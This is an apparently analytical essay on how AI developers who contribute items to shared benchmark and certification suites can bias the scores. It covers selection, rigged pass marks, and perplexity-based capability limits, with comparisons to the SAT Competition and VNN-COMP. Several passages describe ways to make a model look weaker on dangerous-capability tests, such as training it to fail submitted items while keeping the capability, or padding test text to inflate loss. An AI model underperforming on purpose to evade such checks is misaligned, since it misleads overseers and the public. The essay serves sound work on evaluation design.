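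### Readers who expect selection and readers who don't

*Persuasion Bias in Science* (2017), by the same three economists, uses a model in which every quantity is either zero or one, which is closer to pass-or-fail items. A researcher wants an evaluator to approve a drug and can test it in Milan or Copenhagen. The two cities have equal populations, and the drug either works in a city or doesn't. The researcher secretly learns whether it works in one of them. If it does, he runs the trial there; otherwise, he runs it in the other city. A developer is in a similar position if it knows how its model does on one kind of task and can choose which kind to submit.

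Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in a paper also called *Persuasion Bias in Science*, simplified this model for an experiment. In their version, the drug has a 50% chance of working in each city, and the trial there shows without error whether it does. The table gives the evaluator's estimate of the average effect across both cities, where 1 means the drug works in both.

| Trial result | Chance if the city is random | Chance if the researcher selects | Naive reader's estimate | Estimate by a reader who expects selection |
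|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | 50% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Drug fails | 50% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

A *naive* reader takes the evidence at face value, which in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) means assuming that the sender has disclosed the results of every experiment. Suppose a drug may work in Milan, Copenhagen, both or neither, and the reader sees a successful trial from one city. The naive reader concludes that the drug works in that city and has an even chance of working in the other, which averages 0.75. A reader who expects selection concludes only that the drug works in at least one city. It is equally likely to work in both, only in Milan or only in Copenhagen, so this reader's estimate is 0.67. A failure is much more informative than usual to this reader, because it means that the drug works in neither city.

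Selection changes the trial's result only when the drug works in one city but not the other, so that the true average is 0.5. In those cases it can turn a rejection into an approval. Di Tillio and colleagues show that this helps an evaluator whose standard for approval is below 0.5 and harms one whose standard is higher. A safety certifier would presumably have a higher standard, although a pass mark brings other complications.

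If the standard is between 0.67 and 0.75, the researcher loses too. An evaluator who expects selection rejects even a successful trial, but would have approved the same result from an honest trial. The researcher would be better off if he could prove he chose the city at random.

People don't allow for selection as fully as the theory assumes. Degan and colleagues had 54 participants in Montreal play a version of the game with coloured balls. Those in the researcher's role selected in their own favour 84% of the time. With the evaluator's standard at 0.70, a rational evaluator should approve every unselected success and no selected one. Participants in that role approved 51% of the unselected successes and 46% of the selected ones. When a computer played the researcher and always selected, the figures were 65% and 46%. The evaluators discounted selected evidence somewhat, but so little that,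 at every standard tested, researchers gained from being able to select.

The participants knew the rules and played 30 rounds with selection. Readers of a leaderboard may not even know that the developers supplied the items, so the naive estimate is probably closer to how most of them treat published scores.

Suspicion of selective submission can also hurt honest contributors, because readers can't tell who has left items out. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) analyses senders who can leave out observations but can't invent them. The sender's best strategy is to leave out observations until the rest look like natural data from a better case. Readers respond with scepticism, which hurts senders who have little data and disclose all of it. In a shared suite, a small developer that submits the only 100 items it has could look just like a large one that chose its 100 from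 10,000.

Gao's result also suggests that a careful contributor wouldn't submit 100 items that only its own system passes, because the pattern would be too obvious. A's developer could instead submit 48 items that both systems pass, 32 that only A passes, 12 that only B passes and 8 that neither passes, the proportions expected if A's true pass rate were 80% and B's were 60%. With 100 neutral items added, A would score 70% and B 60%. A's 10-point lead would be far smaller than the 50 points in the original example, but nothing in the results would look odd.

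### The incentive to influence a benchmark

Whether a developer bothers to select depends on what it stands to gain. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, include a short model of this choice. Item $j$ starts with a weight $\omega_j^0$ in the benchmark, and firm $i$ can change the weight by spending effort $\ell_i$ on influence:

$$\omega_j = \omega_j^0 + \lambda \ell_i a_{ij}$$

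Here $a_{ij}$ indicates whether the item suits the firm's strengths, and $\lambda$ measures how open the benchmark's design is to influence. The firm's payoff is the reward for its score, minus what it spends on improving the system, optimising it for the benchmark and influencing the design. Choosing items is a special case in which each weight is one or zero. When A's developer submits 100 of its 1,000 candidate items, it gives those a weight of one and the other 900 a weight of zero.

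Esposito and Zhang state in Proposition 5 that when benchmark scores affect market access, regulation or reputation, firms have an incentive to push the benchmark towards areas where they have an advantage. A firm's effort adds weight to the items that suit it. The incentive grows with the stakes, because the extra weight is worth more when the reward rises steeply with the score. It also grows with $\lambda$, which is how easily firms can influence the design, because the same effort then adds more weight.

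The proof takes for granted that more weight on suitable items raises the firm's score. No equation in the model links the two, because the weights affect only the benchmark's validity, which determines how noisy the scores are. The missing step is easy to supply if the score is a weighted average of the system's chances of passing each item:

$$S_i = \frac{\sum_j \omega_j P_{ij}}{\sum_j \omega_j}$$

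Adding weight to an item raises a system's score whenever the system's chance of passing that item is higher than its current average score. An easy item that every system passes can therefore raise all their scores without favouring any of them. A developer that cares only about reaching a pass mark could submit easy items, but one that wants to beat a rival needs items on which the rival does worse.

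Proposition 5 is about incentives, and Esposito and Zhang don't measure how often firms act on them. Their data cover the pay of experts who do AI training and evaluation work. Influence may cost little for a developer that already tests its own model on a large internal pool of items, since the main extra expense is running its rivals' models on them.

The model also covers only one firm at a time, so it leaves out rivals that respond with favourable items of their own and readers who discount scores they distrust. In the A and B example, a rival's response changes the result from 80% against 30% to a tie.

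## Rankings, pass marks and capability limits

The best item for a developer to submit depends on how the organiser uses the scores. In a ranking, only the gap between systems counts, so the value of item *j* to A's developer is $P_{Aj} - P_{Bj}$, the difference between A's and B's chances of passing it. An item that both systems pass 95% of the time is worth nothing. Under a pass mark, only A's own score counts, so the same item is worth 0.95, more than an item that A passes half the time and B never passes. If a high score means that a system is too dangerous to release, A's developer wants items that A fails.

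The earlier example, in which A and B each pass 60% of 1,000 candidate items and their errors are independent, shows how far developers with these aims can move the scores. In each row below, the suite consists only of 100 items from each developer, and both systems repeat their earlier results.

| Use of the scores | What each developer submits | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Items that only its own system passes | 50% | 50% |
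| Pass mark | Random items from those its own system passes | 80% | 80% |
| Limit on dangerous capability | Random items from those its own system fails | 30% | 30% |

### A shared interest in an easy suite

Suppose the pass mark is 70%. System A passes all 100 of its own developer's items and about 60 of the 100 from System B's developer, for a total of about 160 out of 200, or 80%. System B does equally well. Both systems are certified, although neither would pass on a random sample of items. This can happen without either developer running the other's model or intending to lower its score.

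Unreliable results weaken this effect but don't remove it. With the 70% repeat rate used earlier, each system would pass about 88 of its own developer's items and 60 of the other developer's, scoring 74% overall.

Adding contributors helps more, at least in this example. With *k* contributors and equal quotas, each system scores $0.6 + 0.4/k$, which is 80% with two contributors, 70% with four and 68% with five. But this assumes independent errors. In practice, some items are easy for every leading model, and a developer that wants a safe margin has good reason to pick them. If all contributors submit only items that every system passes, every system scores 100%, however many contributors there are.

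In a ranking, B's developer has a reason to complain about items that favour A, but under a pass mark it has little reason to complain about an easy item, because B passes it too. Easy items harm the people who rely on the certificate, who usually can't see the items.

### Using a pass mark to keep rivals out

The developers' interests diverge if one of them gains when the other fails. A passes all of its own developer's items whether or not B passes them, so A's developer can lower B's score without lowering A's. Suppose A's developer submits only items that B fails, while B's developer still picks at random from those that B passes. A scores 80% and B scores 50%, so only A earns a certificate. If B's developer also submits only items that the rival system fails, both systems score 50% and fail.

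If each developer would rather see its rival fail, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Submitting hostile items is better for each developer whatever the other does, but both would prefer two certificates to none. Players who meet repeatedly can often sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate, and quarterly updates to the suite would give developers many chances to do so. Established contributors may therefore refrain from submitting hostile items, though there seems to be no direct evidence of how AI developers would behave.

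A developer that contributes no items can't retaliate. Suppose a third system, C, also passes 60% of items, with errors independent of A's and B's. On about 144 of the 1,000 candidate items, A and B both pass and C fails. If the developers of A and B fill their quotas with these items, A and B score 100% and C scores zero. Smaller companies outside the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could end up in C's position.

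The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the general strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can profit by raising its competitors' costs, even if its own costs also rise. Unlike predatory pricing, this doesn't require the firm to sell at a loss until its rivals leave the market. The firm can profit even if they stay in business, because higher costs make them sell less or charge more. It gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost.

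A costly certificate could benefit a large developer. Suppose an item requires a monitoring system that costs any developer $10 million a year. A company with 100 million subscribers pays 10 cents per subscriber, while a company with one million pays $10. If the smaller company raises its prices or leaves the market, and the larger one can then charge each subscriber 50 cents more a year, the larger one gains $40 million a year after paying for the system.

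But a requirement can be expensive for small developers and still be justified. If a company can't afford to check whether its model helps people make biological weapons, refusing it a certificate may be right. So a small company's failure isn't enough to show that someone chose the items to exclude it. The organiser can ask whether each item tests a risk the suite was meant to cover, and whether a developer could use a cheaper method to show that it had dealt with that risk.

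### Tests on which developers want low scores

Some tests measure whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a high score could delay a release or bring closer oversight. If the Standards Authority used such tests to decide which models need assessment, a developer whose model scored low might avoid further assessment.

On these tests, making the items harder makes the suite more lenient. An item that no model can pass makes every model seem harmless, even though the item looks rigorous. A strict scoring rule can have the same effect. Suppose an item asks an agent to break into a simulated network and counts only full control as a pass. A model that completes nine of the ten steps scores zero, although a moderately skilled attacker might be able to complete the tenth. Organisers are used to discarding items that are too easy, but here they would need to look for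 items that are too hard.

### Capability limits based on perplexity

The limits on superintelligence that OpenAI's leaders proposed on 30 November 2026 would also give developers a reason to want poor results. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that each step up in capability would require safeguards. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

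Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the average loss and the perplexity are

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^L$$

A model with a perplexity of two is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

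*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began solving open mathematics problems once the loss reached about 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). He wants developers to commit to a common limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a specific milestone.

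Whoever chooses the text for a perplexity test could bias the result, even though the test has no questions, answer key or graders. According to the Rupture Brief, OpenAI uses internal code that it keeps out of training, and each laboratory measures loss on its own code. Each company therefore supplies the text, runs the test and has its own model tested.

Under a limit, a company would want text that its model predicts badly, and it wouldn't need much. Suppose the limit is a loss of 0.70 and a model's loss on ordinary code is 0.66, so it has crossed the limit. If 2% of the tokens instead come from something close to random, such as automatically generated identifiers, and the model's loss on those is 3, the average becomes

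$$0.98 \times 0.66 + 0.02 \times 3 \approx 0.71$$

The model now appears to be within the limit. Real code contains such strings, so their presence wouldn't prove that anyone had manipulated the test.

The way a model splits text into tokens also affects its average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625, and only the second seems to have crossed the limit. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this particular problem.

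Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own losses, but argued that the measure has three drawbacks as a limit. First, it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports another example from Kaplan's post, in which GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower index score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

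Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) also calls the measure gameable, and suggests that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary English badly. Having an outsider choose the text wouldn't prevent this, because the developer manipulates the model instead. The third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

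It is less clear how much the choice of text matters when nobody is manipulating it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated that openly available models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall. The estimate was similar whether the text was code, web pages or a mixture. This suggests that the choice between ordinary kinds of text may matter little for measuring trends, but Ivanov didn't test texts chosen to make a model look weak.

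The proposals do not specify who would choose a common text. Pachocki acknowledges that comparing laboratories is difficult, and the Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in either OpenAI essay. If each laboratory supplied part of the text, it would prefer passages unlike its own model's training data, and all the laboratories could accept passages that are hard for all their models.

Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories. They could choose the held-out text and test every new model on it. That would show whether a company's loss was falling, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers the most important thing to learn at first. A common numerical limit would also require the companies' scales to match.

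Kaplan also wants developers to track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Those measures would need test items too, and a developer trying to stay under a limit would prefer hard ones.

### Knowing one's own items in advance

Besides selecting which items to submit, contributors can train for them, because they know their own items before the test. Suppose A's developer submits 100 items chosen at random, then trains A until it passes them all. If the suite also contains 100 neutral items, A scores 80% instead of 60%, the same as if its developer had submitted only items that A already passed. Requiring contributors to choose items at random would not prevent this, but excluding each developer's items from its own score would.

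Training also gives a contributor more items to choose from. In a ranking against B, A's developer could use only the 240 items that A passed and B failed if it did no training. If it can train A on the items it submits, it can use any of the 400 that B failed, including the 160 that A failed too. The advantage from selection shrinks when A's developer releases a new version, but the developer can train each new version on the same items. On a test of dangerous capability, it could instead train the model to refuse or fail the items it submitted while leaving the capability intact.

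Knowing a test item in advance can give a developer an advantage even if it isn't trying to cheat. A company that catches its agent using a stolen password will probably fix the fault before turning the incident into a test item. Its next model passes because the company has corrected that mistake, while rivals' models face the situation for the first time. The improvement may be real, but passing the item is weak evidence of how the company's model would handle other temptations.

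Any developer can train on items that have become public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* says that this set of programming tasks, which the company first published in August 2024, is increasingly contaminated, and recommends another benchmark. In a secret suite, a contributor can train from the first day, but only on its own items, and its rivals can't train on those.

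### Models of training for the test

Several recent economic models examine how much developers gain by training for a benchmark. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse a ranking in which each developer knows how able all the models are and can pay to raise its own model's score without making the model more able in general. The model in place *r* can move up one place with effort $e_r$. This isn't worthwhile if

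$$c(e_r) \geq R_{r-1} - R_r$$

where $c(e_r)$ is the cost of the effort and $R_r$ is the reward for place *r*. If this holds for every neighbouring pair, there is a stable outcome in which nobody trains for the test and the ranking reflects true ability. If it fails for even one pair, no stable outcome exists, at least when developers choose fixed levels of effort. Developers always have a reason to change how much they train, and Chen and colleagues argue that this describes current leaderboards, where small improvements can change a model's rank.

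Their remedy is *tune-before-test*, in which the organiser trains every model on the same benchmark-specific data before scoring it. Further training then raises scores much less. They estimated the effect with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without the common training, 18 extra steps were enough to change the ranking, compared with an estimated 384,668 after 3,000 common steps. The larger number is extrapolated from curves fitted on one benchmark, so its exact size means little.

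The smaller number matters more for contributors because 18 steps, at eight examples each, used just 144 examples. The contributor in the running example still has 900 items after submitting 100, which is more than enough for that kind of training.

An organiser could ask each contributor for extra items and train every system on them before the test. Rivals' systems would then learn the contributor's formats and typical tasks, but the contributor would still know its exact items in the final test. The organiser would also need permission to train the companies' closed models. On a test of safe behaviour, the shared training could teach every model to behave well on that kind of item, so the organiser would be certifying versions that nobody releases. The training makes more sense on a test of dangerous capabilities, because the results then show what a model can do after someone has trained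 it for the task.

Chen and colleagues find that when only the top few places are rewarded, the incentive to train for the test is greatest near the cutoff. A pass mark should have a similar effect. If the pass mark is 70%, a developer whose model scores 68% has a strong reason to train for the test, while one whose model scores 90% has almost none.

Keeping the tasks secret can encourage developers to train more broadly. Truong, Wang and colleagues show in *Strategic Evaluation* that a developer facing a random task from a private set does best by preparing for every task it thinks might come up. But each round reveals some tasks, and the bound on the resulting loss to society grows in proportion to $m/(m+|F|)$, where $m$ is the number of tasks revealed and $|F|$ is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks, this fraction is about 5% after 50 are revealed and 17% after 200.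 In this analysis, the evaluator supplies all the tasks. In a shared suite, contributors would know some of them before the first round, so secrecy would mainly encourage developers who contributed no tasks to train broadly.

In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) model a single laboratory that puts its effort where it can most easily raise the weighted score. The benchmark's designer chooses the weights but works with a fixed set of items. A laboratory that contributed items could also submit ones that are easy for it to improve on and hard for its rivals.

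*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models competition between developers that invest to beat one another in categories such as mathematics and coding. In data from two services that track or route model use, developers improved most where they lagged but kept their particular strengths. The category weights are fixed in this model too. If a developer wins 70% of comparisons in coding and 40% in mathematics, moving a tenth of the total weight from mathematics to coding raises its overall win rate by three percentage points. A contributor could get the same gain by submitting more coding items, without improving its AI model.

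## Whether rival contributors cancel each other's bias

If one developer submits items that suit its own system, its rivals can respond with items that suit theirs. When two developers each submit 100 items that only their own system passes, the systems tie on those items, whichever is better. Yet Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, describe a prevalent view that opposing sides bring out the truth, as when judges hear both plaintiffs and defendants, or the US Congress hears from supporters and opponents of a bill.

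### The argument for competition

Applied to a shared suite, the argument is that a reader who knows which developer submitted each item can reach a fair conclusion, even though neither developer tried to be fair. Two rival developers each want readers to think their own system is better, and each can look for tasks on which the other's system fails. Anyone can confirm those failures by running the items, so the reader can compare the evidence from both sides.

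Economists have found that rivals cancel each other's bias only under certain conditions. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition can either increase or reduce the information revealed.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed a favourable case in 1986, in which the parties can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. As Gentzkow and Kamenica put the condition, all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. This holds when two sides have exactly opposite interests, because any fact that hurts one side helps the other. The model also assumes that the informed parties all know the same things, as does most work on the subject, according to *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026). AI developers don't fit this assumption well, because each has months of internal test results on its own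 model and much less on its rivals'.

*Advocates* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, gives a different reason for using opposed parties, which is that they make a thorough search cheaper to pay for. Suppose a decision-maker will change the status quo only if all the evidence points one way, and a search for evidence on either side succeeds 40% of the time. An investigator who earns a bonus whenever the status quo changes has a 40% chance of the bonus after searching one side. Searching both sides raises this only to 48%, because finding evidence on both leaves the status quo in place. The investigator may therefore skip the second search. If the decision-maker instead hires two advocates and pays each only for a decision in their favour, each has a 24% chance of a bonus when both search, and no chance without searching.

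This result requires a decision-maker who can commit to such payments. As Kartik and colleagues note, most of the analysis concerns investigators with no stake of their own. It supports hiring one outside team to look for A's failures and another to look for B's. Developers already have a stake in the outcome, and the organiser doesn't pay them according to the decision, so the result is less informative about them.

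Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition is that each party, whatever the others do, can move the outcome to any more informative one by acting alone. When this holds, parties who compete never reveal less than they would if they colluded, no matter what they want the reader to believe. A suite with quotas doesn't meet the condition, because a contributor limited to 100 items can't fill all the gaps that the others leave. Even a suite that is as informative as the one developers would choose together may show very little, because developers facing a pass mark share an interest in easy items.

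### When rivalry reveals the better system

The rivals' biases cancel in a modified version of the earlier example. Suppose there are no quotas, A passes 70% of the 1,000 candidate items, and B passes 50%. A's developer can submit all 350 items that only A passes, and B's developer can submit all 150 that only B passes. A then leads by 200 items, or 20% of the candidate pool, which is exactly the gap between the two systems' pass rates.

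In general, if $N$ is the size of the pool, $n_A$ the number of items that only A passes and $n_B$ the number that only B passes, then

$$\frac{n_A - n_B}{N} = p_A - p_B$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the systems' pass rates on the pool. The errors don't have to be independent, because the items that both systems pass add equally to the two rates. The ordinary scores would still mislead, since A would pass 350 of the 500 submitted items (70%) and B only 150 (30%), doubling the real gap. But a reader who had the two counts and the size of the pool could work out the truth from two completely biased contributions.

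The calculation no longer holds if the developers have unequal resources. Suppose B's developer writes and screens 3,000 items of the same kind while A's developer still screens 1,000. B's developer now finds about 450 items that only B passes, against 350 for A, so B seems better even though it is the worse system. A reader could correct for this by dividing each count by the number of items screened, but only the contributors know those numbers.

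Each developer also needs access to the other's system. If the organiser tests models before release, as Hassabis proposed, rivals can screen their items only against older versions. This would reveal only some of the new model's weaknesses.

### Failures that no contributor wants to expose

Milgrom and Roberts's condition fails when every developer would prefer to hide the same fact. In the original example, A and B both fail 160 of the 1,000 candidate items. Neither gains by submitting one of these items if they are ranked against each other, and submitting one would hurt both if they had to reach a pass mark. A suite built only from their submissions could therefore contain none of the 160.

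Items that every system fails may matter most in a safety test. Suppose every leading agent fails the password test described earlier. A certificate needs to include that test, even though a ranking can omit it because it doesn't separate the systems. Customers and the public have the strongest interest in exposing the problem, but they supply no items. Rivalry between developers therefore can't replace a contributor whose own system isn't being scored.

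Small developers that aren't contributors have a similar problem. On about 96 of the same 1,000 items, system C from the earlier example passes while A and B both fail. Only C's developer benefits from submitting these items, so if it isn't a contributor, the suite may not show what C does better.

### What readers can check

Anyone with access to B can check that it fails a particular item, but not how many similar items it passes. In models like Milgrom and Roberts's, verification is powerful because a party can't misstate what it discloses, and a reader can treat silence as a bad sign. But readers of test results usually care about the pass rate over a whole class of tasks, and a single item proves something much narrower.

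Publishing the results by contributor can show readers that something is wrong, but not necessarily which system to choose. In the example of the tie, each system would pass all of its own developer's items and none of the other developer's. The breakdown would be the same whether the two systems were equally good or A was 20 percentage points better.

Experimental evidence suggests that competition helps, but only partly. *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021) compared games with one persuader and two. Two persuaders together revealed more than one did alone, though not everything, and the person they were trying to persuade earned more.

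### Whether more contributors investigate more

One model suggests that inviting more developers could solve these problems, but its setting differs from a shared suite. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), similar competitors each decide how much to reveal about the quality of their own proposal, and a receiver picks one. Each reveals more as the number of competitors grows, and with infinitely many they reveal everything. This resembles companies publishing tests of their own models to win customers. In a shared suite, each item reveals something about every system, so a contributor can't provide information about its own model alone.

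Kartik and colleagues find that when evidence is expensive to gather, adding experts can leave a decision-maker worse off, even if the new experts have the opposite bias, because each expert then investigates less.

A numerical example shows why. Suppose there is an even chance that system A is safe, and its developer can run an investigation that settles the question half the time. The developer publishes the answer if A is safe and withholds it if A isn't. A reader who sees nothing published concludes that the chance A is safe is one in three. Proof of safety would raise that to 1, a gain of 0.67 for the developer.

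Now suppose B's developer also investigates A, with the same chance of success, and publishes only proof that A is unsafe. If neither company publishes anything, the reader puts the chance that A is safe back at one half, since B's developer would have published any proof that A is unsafe. Proof of safety now gains A's developer only 0.5. Its investigation is therefore worth a quarter less than before, and it may not investigate if the work is expensive.

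The general result assumes that experts value equal shifts in the reader's belief equally, so that moving it from 50% to 60% is worth as much as moving it from 80% to 90%. A developer facing a pass mark cares mainly about passing, and one in a ranking cares about its place, so the result doesn't apply directly to either. It still undermines the assumption that a suite with eight contributors must rest on more testing than one with four.

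Kartik and colleagues (2026) consider experts who already have their information and decide only whether to disclose it. Without costs, each expert discloses as much as they would alone. If disclosure is costly, each discloses less as the others disclose more, and adding an expert can make the decision-maker worse off, even when the two experts have opposite biases. If concealment is costly, each discloses more as the others disclose more, and adding an expert always helps the decision-maker.

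Both kinds of cost could arise in AI testing. Disclosure has a cost because submitting an item may show rivals how a company tests its models or where an earlier version failed. Concealment would have a cost if organisers penalised developers for hiding known failures. In the paper's example from another industry, US regulators fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for not reporting hundreds of death and injury claims. A penalty like that needs someone who can discover what a company left out. It also works better for specific incidents than for a large pool of test items, most of which a contributor has to hold back anyway.

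### The SAT Competition

Contests between solvers, programs that try to solve logic problems, show what happens when competitors supply the problems. In the SAT Competition, each problem is a long logical formula, and the solver has to find values for the variables that make the formula true or establish that there are none.

The 2026 rules on the SAT Competition's *Benchmarks* page require each team in the main track to submit 20 problems that earlier competitions haven't used. At least ten must be too hard for MiniSat, a much older solver, to solve in a minute, but easy enough for the team's own solver to solve within an hour.

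The lower limit is the same for everyone, but the upper limit depends on who submits the problem. If a team's solver takes 50 minutes on a problem, it counts towards the team's ten even if every rival takes three hours. A problem that rivals solve in five minutes doesn't count if the team's own solver can't finish it in an hour. The rule presumably exists to keep out problems that nobody can solve, but it also requires each team to select half its quota from problems its own solver can finish within an hour.

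With equal quotas, the rule gives every team the same head start, which shrinks as more teams take part. If 20 teams submitted 20 problems each and the organisers used them all, the ten that a solver was known to solve would make up 2.5% of the total. With four contributors, which is closer to the number of leading AI developers, they would make up 12.5%. The organisers could remove the asymmetry by using the previous year's winner to set the upper limit, or by accepting any problem that at least one entrant can solve.

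Teams also have to submit a one- or two-page description of where each family of problems came from and how they generated it, which the organisers publish. These descriptions would help a reader spot an odd source, but not find out how many other problems the team tried first. The organisers make the final selection, but the page lists their method only as "TBA".

### Time limits, votes and weights in VNN-COMP

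The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares tools that try to prove that a neural network behaves as required, for instance that no tiny change to an image will make it misread a traffic sign. The organisers' report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), gives results for seven tools. A tool earned ten points for each correct proof or valid counterexample, lost 150 for each wrong answer, and earned nothing when it ran out of time.

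In VNN-COMP, a "benchmark" is a group of related items. The 2025 contest had 16 benchmarks in a regular track, which determined the main ranking, and nine in an extended track. Members of competing teams proposed at least 12 of the 25.

The organisers have openly encouraged contributors to submit items that favour their own tools. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) advises developers of very specialised tools to submit a benchmark that highlights the specialisation. This makes sense if the aim is to show engineers what each tool does well, but it is awkward if readers look only at the overall winner.

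Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits, subject to a total of six hours. If a team's tool needs 50 seconds for a typical item and its rivals' tools need two minutes, the team could set the limit at one minute. The recent contests gave no bonus for speed, so a tool got full points for finishing just inside the limit and none for finishing just outside it. A short limit can also have an honest purpose. The team behind a tool called CORA chose one to encourage fast verification, and three rival tools then beat CORA on that benchmark.

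In VNN-COMP, a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. Each tool's team has one vote, according to the competition's website. Teams have a reason to vote for benchmarks their own tools can handle, so a benchmark that exposes a weakness shared by most of the tools may not get enough votes.

The results fit this pattern. On average, 6.0 of the seven tools had a result on each regular benchmark, compared with 2.9 on each extended one. On two of the extended benchmarks, only the overall winner had a result. The causation could also be reversed, since teams may not bother to support benchmarks that don't count towards the main ranking. Voting didn't keep every difficult benchmark out of the regular track, which included one where only three tools had results.

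The voters and organisers also overlapped. Six of the 11 people who chaired parts of the 2025 contest belonged to competing teams, and a seventh had helped develop the winning tool.

Every benchmark counts equally, whatever its size. The best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportion of that. The cersyve benchmark had 12 items and safeNLP had 1,080, so each cersyve item was worth 90 times as much. CORA answered 11 of the 12 cersyve items correctly but lost all 100 points because it got the other one wrong. Equal weights stop a team from gaining influence by putting thousands of items into one benchmark. They also reward a team for spreading its items over several benchmarks, because each new one that gets enough votes adds another 100 points.

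The organisers used to limit how many benchmarks each team could contribute. Brix, Müller and colleagues report that a team could propose one in 2021 and could submit or endorse two in 2022. In 2022 the organisers also made it compulsory to generate fresh random items for the final evaluation, so a proposer could choose the kind of item but not the exact ones. By 2025, the team behind the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had seven benchmarks in the contest, several of them carried over from earlier years. Its four benchmarks in the regular track accounted for a quarter of the available points.

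### How the proposers' own tools ranked

The table lists every 2025 benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues attribute to a competing team or its members, along with the result that team's tool got on it.

| Tool (overall place) | Benchmark from its team | Track | Place on that benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (1st) | NN4Sys | Regular | 1st of 6 | 100 |
| | TinyImageNet | Regular | 1st of 5 | 100 |
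| | SoundnessBench | Regular | 1st of 3 | 100 |
| | CIFAR100 | Regular | 2nd of 5 | 67.9 |
| | ViT | Extended | 1st of 3 | 100 |
| | LSNC-ReLU | Extended | Only tool with a result | 100 |
| | Yolo | Extended | 2nd of 4 | 85.9 |
| NeuralSAT (2nd) | Relusplitter | Extended | No result | – |
| CORA (4th) | CORA | Regular | 4th of 6 | 93.5 |
| nnenum (6th) | LinearizeNN | Regular | Tied 1st with five others | 100 |
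| | cGAN | Regular | 5th of 6 | 81.0 |
| | VGGNet16 | Extended | 2nd of 4 | 83.3 |

Proposing a benchmark didn't guarantee a win. CORA came fourth on its own team's benchmark, the same as its overall place, and NeuralSAT had no result on the benchmark that one of its developers co-wrote.

The winner's results look more suspicious. α,β-CROWN beat NeuralSAT by 136.7 points in the regular track, and 115.7 of those came from the four benchmarks its team had proposed. It would still have won without them, but by only 21.0 points, with 1,199.0 to NeuralSAT's 1,178.0 on the other 12 benchmarks.

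A tool's *own-item advantage* is how much better it does on its own team's items than on the rest, minus the same difference for the other tools. Estimated roughly from the tables and averaged over the regular benchmarks, this advantage is about 39 points for α,β-CROWN, 40 for CORA and 31 for nnenum, on a scale where each benchmark is worth 100.

These figures overstate how much the benchmarks favoured their proposers, because a tool scores zero on any benchmark it doesn't enter, and teams naturally propose benchmarks their own tools can run. CORA's figure comes from a single benchmark. Leaving out a team's own benchmarks wouldn't have changed where any of the three tools placed.

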